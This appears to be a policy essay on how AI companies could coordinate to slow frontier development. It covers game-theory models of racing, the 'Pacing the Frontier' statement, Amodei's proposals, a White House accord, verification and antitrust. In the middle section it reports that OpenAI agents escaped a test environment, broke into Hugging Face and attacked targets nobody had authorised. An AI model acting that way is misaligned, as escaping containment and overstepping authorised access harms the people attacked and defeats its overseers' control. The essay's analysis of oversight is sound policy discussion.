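A two-company game shows why Anthropic's reasoning depends so heavily on what it expects others to do. Each company either holds back or races. The scores below are illustrative, and Company A's is listed first in each pair.

| | Company B holds back | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

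Both companies like mutual restraint best, perhaps because they fear losing control of what they build. But holding back alone is the worst outcome for either company. Let *p* be Company A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. If A holds back, its expected score is 4*p*. If A races, it is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better for A only when *p* exceeds two thirds.

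Now suppose the market rewards a company that races alone, raising its score from 3 to 5. A's expected score from racing rises to 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which no amount of trust can solve, because even a company that is sure its rival will hold back does better by racing.

If a penalty takes 1.5 points from the score of a company that races, whether or not the other company races too, the expected score from racing falls to 0.5 + 3*p*.

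| Version of the game | Holding back | Racing | Holding back is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial reward | 4*p* | 2 + *p* | *p* is above 2/3 |
| Lone racer gets 5 | 4*p* | 2 + 3*p* | Never |
| Lone racer gets 5, racing costs 1.5 | 4*p* | 0.5 + 3*p* | *p* is above 1/2 |

The penalty has to be more than 1, the amount a company gains by racing when its rival holds back. It could be a fine, a lost contract or the departure of good researchers. Even with the penalty, companies need to trust each other, because a company that thinks its rival will probably race will race too.

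*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, which is *p* in the game. The other four correspond to the game's scores, because cooperation is easier when companies gain more by holding back together, lose less by holding back alone, gain less by racing alone, or suffer more when everyone races. In the first version of the game, shifting any one of these scores by one point in the helpful direction lowers the necessary *p* from two thirds to one half. So a government could make restraint easier without punishing anyone, for instance by compensating a company that held back alone.

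#### A race with a head start

The companies in this game are equals, but in practice one is usually ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models that situation. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's level of safety, *s*, is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

Each team gets 0 if there is a disaster and 1 if it wins safely. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it hates losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

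Suppose everyone knows how capable each team is, and the leader has a head start of *d*, measured on the same scale as safety. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second-place team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the second-place team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore try to overtake if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below *d*/*e* to prevent this.

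With a head start of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution. Anthropic's promise to delay for as long as it has a significant lead follows a similar logic, since the company would use its lead for safety.

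Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut precautions just enough to beat them. Askell and her colleagues, by contrast, wanted companies to open more of their work to scrutiny. These conclusions are compatible, because scrutiny can show how carefully a rival is working as well as how far it has got. In *Racing to the Precipice* teams can't make agreements, so information about a rival's progress can only make them hurry. Companies that had agreed on a limit would need the same information to check that everyone was keeping to it.

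Real companies differ from the teams in this model, since several can make money at once and none is sure there will be a single winner. That should make losing less bad and precautions easier to take. But many of them believe AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and a small lead might then grow very quickly.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

That belief caused much of the alarm in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause, the first frontier lab to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause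 its training.

A week later, employees of several AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated research might speed up AI until nobody could understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

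The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

#### Who signed

Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. The Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) reported more than 1,300 by 4 August. In it, the New Jersey congressman backed the statement and called for mandatory rules.

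The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced a count by company from the first evening.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but they understate support among senior researchers, whom the organisers seem to have approached first. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names. Some may have thought it risky to be named even though their bosses had signed.

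OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. This makes it very different from Google employees' 2018 letter about Project Maven. A reader of thezvi's post said that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management. These employees were pressing the government, with management's approval, and the reader doubted that Washington would give an international body any control over a technology with military uses. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such statements are very useful because they give officials cover to act.

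#### What the signatories disagreed about

The personal comments published with the statement show how little the signatories had agreed on. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described several. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design a mechanism voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped whatever emerged would not become excessive.

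Nate Soares of MIRI, who had introduced its policy of secrecy in 2018, welcomed the statement but thought it far too mild. It opened with the claim that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed", and he compared this to engineers describing a bridge that some experts expected to collapse. He wanted the statement to ask for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. He also doubted that "security measures" would be any use against a superintelligent machine. Critics on the other side saw the statement as the beginning of an international tyranny, or as an attempt by the companies to protect their profits.

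thezvi defended the vagueness. People could sign if they thought preparation sensible, whatever they believed about the size of the danger, and a demand to stop would have lost many of them. This is true, but a vague statement is also less useful to a company trying to guess what its rivals will do. It showed that senior people at competing companies wanted to be able to slow down. It didn't show when they would want to, or whether any of them would hold back if a rival did not.

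Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' words suggest that at least some of them would rather slow down together than win. Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that nobody would stop alone and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Someone who believes that racing may kill everyone prefers mutual restraint and mainly needs assurance that others will hold back. But companies also have investors, who may see the same choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios noted that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI.

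### From a petition to proposals

In August OpenAI announced that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards.

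On 12 September Amodei went further than the July statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January he had thought a slowdown basically impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

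Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause pointless in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers by studying them for longer. Current models do both, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. A delay only helps if somebody uses the time, so anyone who proposes one should explain what researchers would do with it.

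He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

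Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever others did, but it did not commit to slowing down alone. Puel called the company's unilateral measures modest, which is fair, though the other two steps would also need outside evaluators to work.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk, who sells Anthropic a good deal of data centre capacity, wrote that "Dario is right". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, but limits on the pace of the leading developers would restrain Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

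#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord was voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

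The accord therefore adopted some of the measures for checking a slowdown, but not the slowdown itself. These may still be useful, because companies are more likely to agree to inspection while it is a small burden. xAI, which was not on the July list, also joined the accord.

In November, Amodei (2026) called on Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to pass a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then.

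#### How to measure a limit

Amodei presented his principles as an early outline of a law. Any such law would need a measure of capability that competing companies accept.

One simple candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower is better. To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gives to each word that comes next. Suppose these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for four words. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

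Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that a tester can calculate with little compute. It has also fallen fairly smoothly as companies have trained larger models, so they could tell when they were approaching a limit.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. A company can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. If a limit applied only to perplexity, companies would focus on improving abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

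Any single measure would have this problem. A limit could, for example, combine several tests with a cap on the computing power used in training, so that a company would have to game all of them.

### What would make a promise believable?

#### Verification

Outsiders can easily tell whether a company has released a model's weights, but it is much harder to tell whether the company is holding back in training, because companies train models privately and use them internally before anyone else knows they exist. Competitors who can't check a promise to slow down therefore have almost no reason to rely on it.

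The third version of the game shows how much inspection matters. A company that races now incurs the penalty of 1.5 only if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *q*. The average penalty is therefore 1.5*q*, and holding back is better only when *p* is above 2 − 1.5*q*. If inspectors always catch a racing company, a company has to be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back, as before. If they catch it 80% of the time, it has to be more than 80% sure. If they catch it two thirds of the time or less, holding back is never better.

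Embedded evaluators could raise both *q* and *p*. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as one possible evaluator, and compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Evaluators with that access could examine the whole training process as well as the finished model. But they would need to be independent. Under the RSP, Anthropic's external reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like it. Competitors would also need to see the evaluators' findings to be reassured by them.

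Independent judges would also help with pledges that companies now interpret for themselves. OpenAI had promised to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in the company's safety policy. After the Hugging Face incident, several outside experts thought OpenAI's agents might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan reported on it in July.

Checking foreign developers would be harder because they are unlikely to let American evaluators into their offices, but technical methods might help. thezvi pointed to research shared by MIRI which found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information about them. An inspector could in principle rerun a small sample of the developer's work and compare the numbers. This would confirm what the developer had reported about its known computers, but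 it would not find a hidden data centre.

#### Antitrust law

Even companies that trusted one another might not be allowed to agree to slow down. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products looks a lot like one. Wanting to protect the public may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

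Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties when he signed the July statement, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". This partly explains why the employees addressed the government. Companies are generally allowed to ask for a law that restrains all of them, even where a private agreement to the same restraint would be illegal.

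Companies can also act separately, without any agreement. In its appendix, Anthropic publicly promises what it will do if others behave in certain ways. Agreeing on how to measure capability is probably less risky than agreeing on a limit. But each company can change its mind about a separate promise, as Anthropic did in February, so Congress would probably have to provide an exemption or set the limits itself.

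#### Government backing

A government can penalize companies that never accepted the norm, which researchers' disapproval cannot do. The government can also send in inspectors the companies did not choose. After Amodei's September essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a national testing law that could block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe.

Amodei thinks that companies can do some of this themselves through what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In the game, a reward for holding back has the same effect as an equal penalty for racing. Anthropic's success in hiring makes his account plausible, but he has more reason than anyone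 to believe it. Adopting a practice that attracts recruits may also be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

Government power also has drawbacks. Nolan reported that the Trump administration restricted frontier models that summer with few rules and little transparency. Companies will be less willing to support a speed limit if they expect officials to use it against them or to exempt a favoured rival. Clear thresholds and independent evaluators would reduce this risk.

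American law would also leave Chinese developers free to race. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thought a US-China agreement would be enough to begin with. By November the two governments had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than inspecting each other's data centres.

Until they agree on more, American companies can slow down together only by using up their lead. Epoch AI estimates that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, are only about four months behind, whereas Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Slower progress in America would also slow any rivals that distill American models, though nobody knows by how much.
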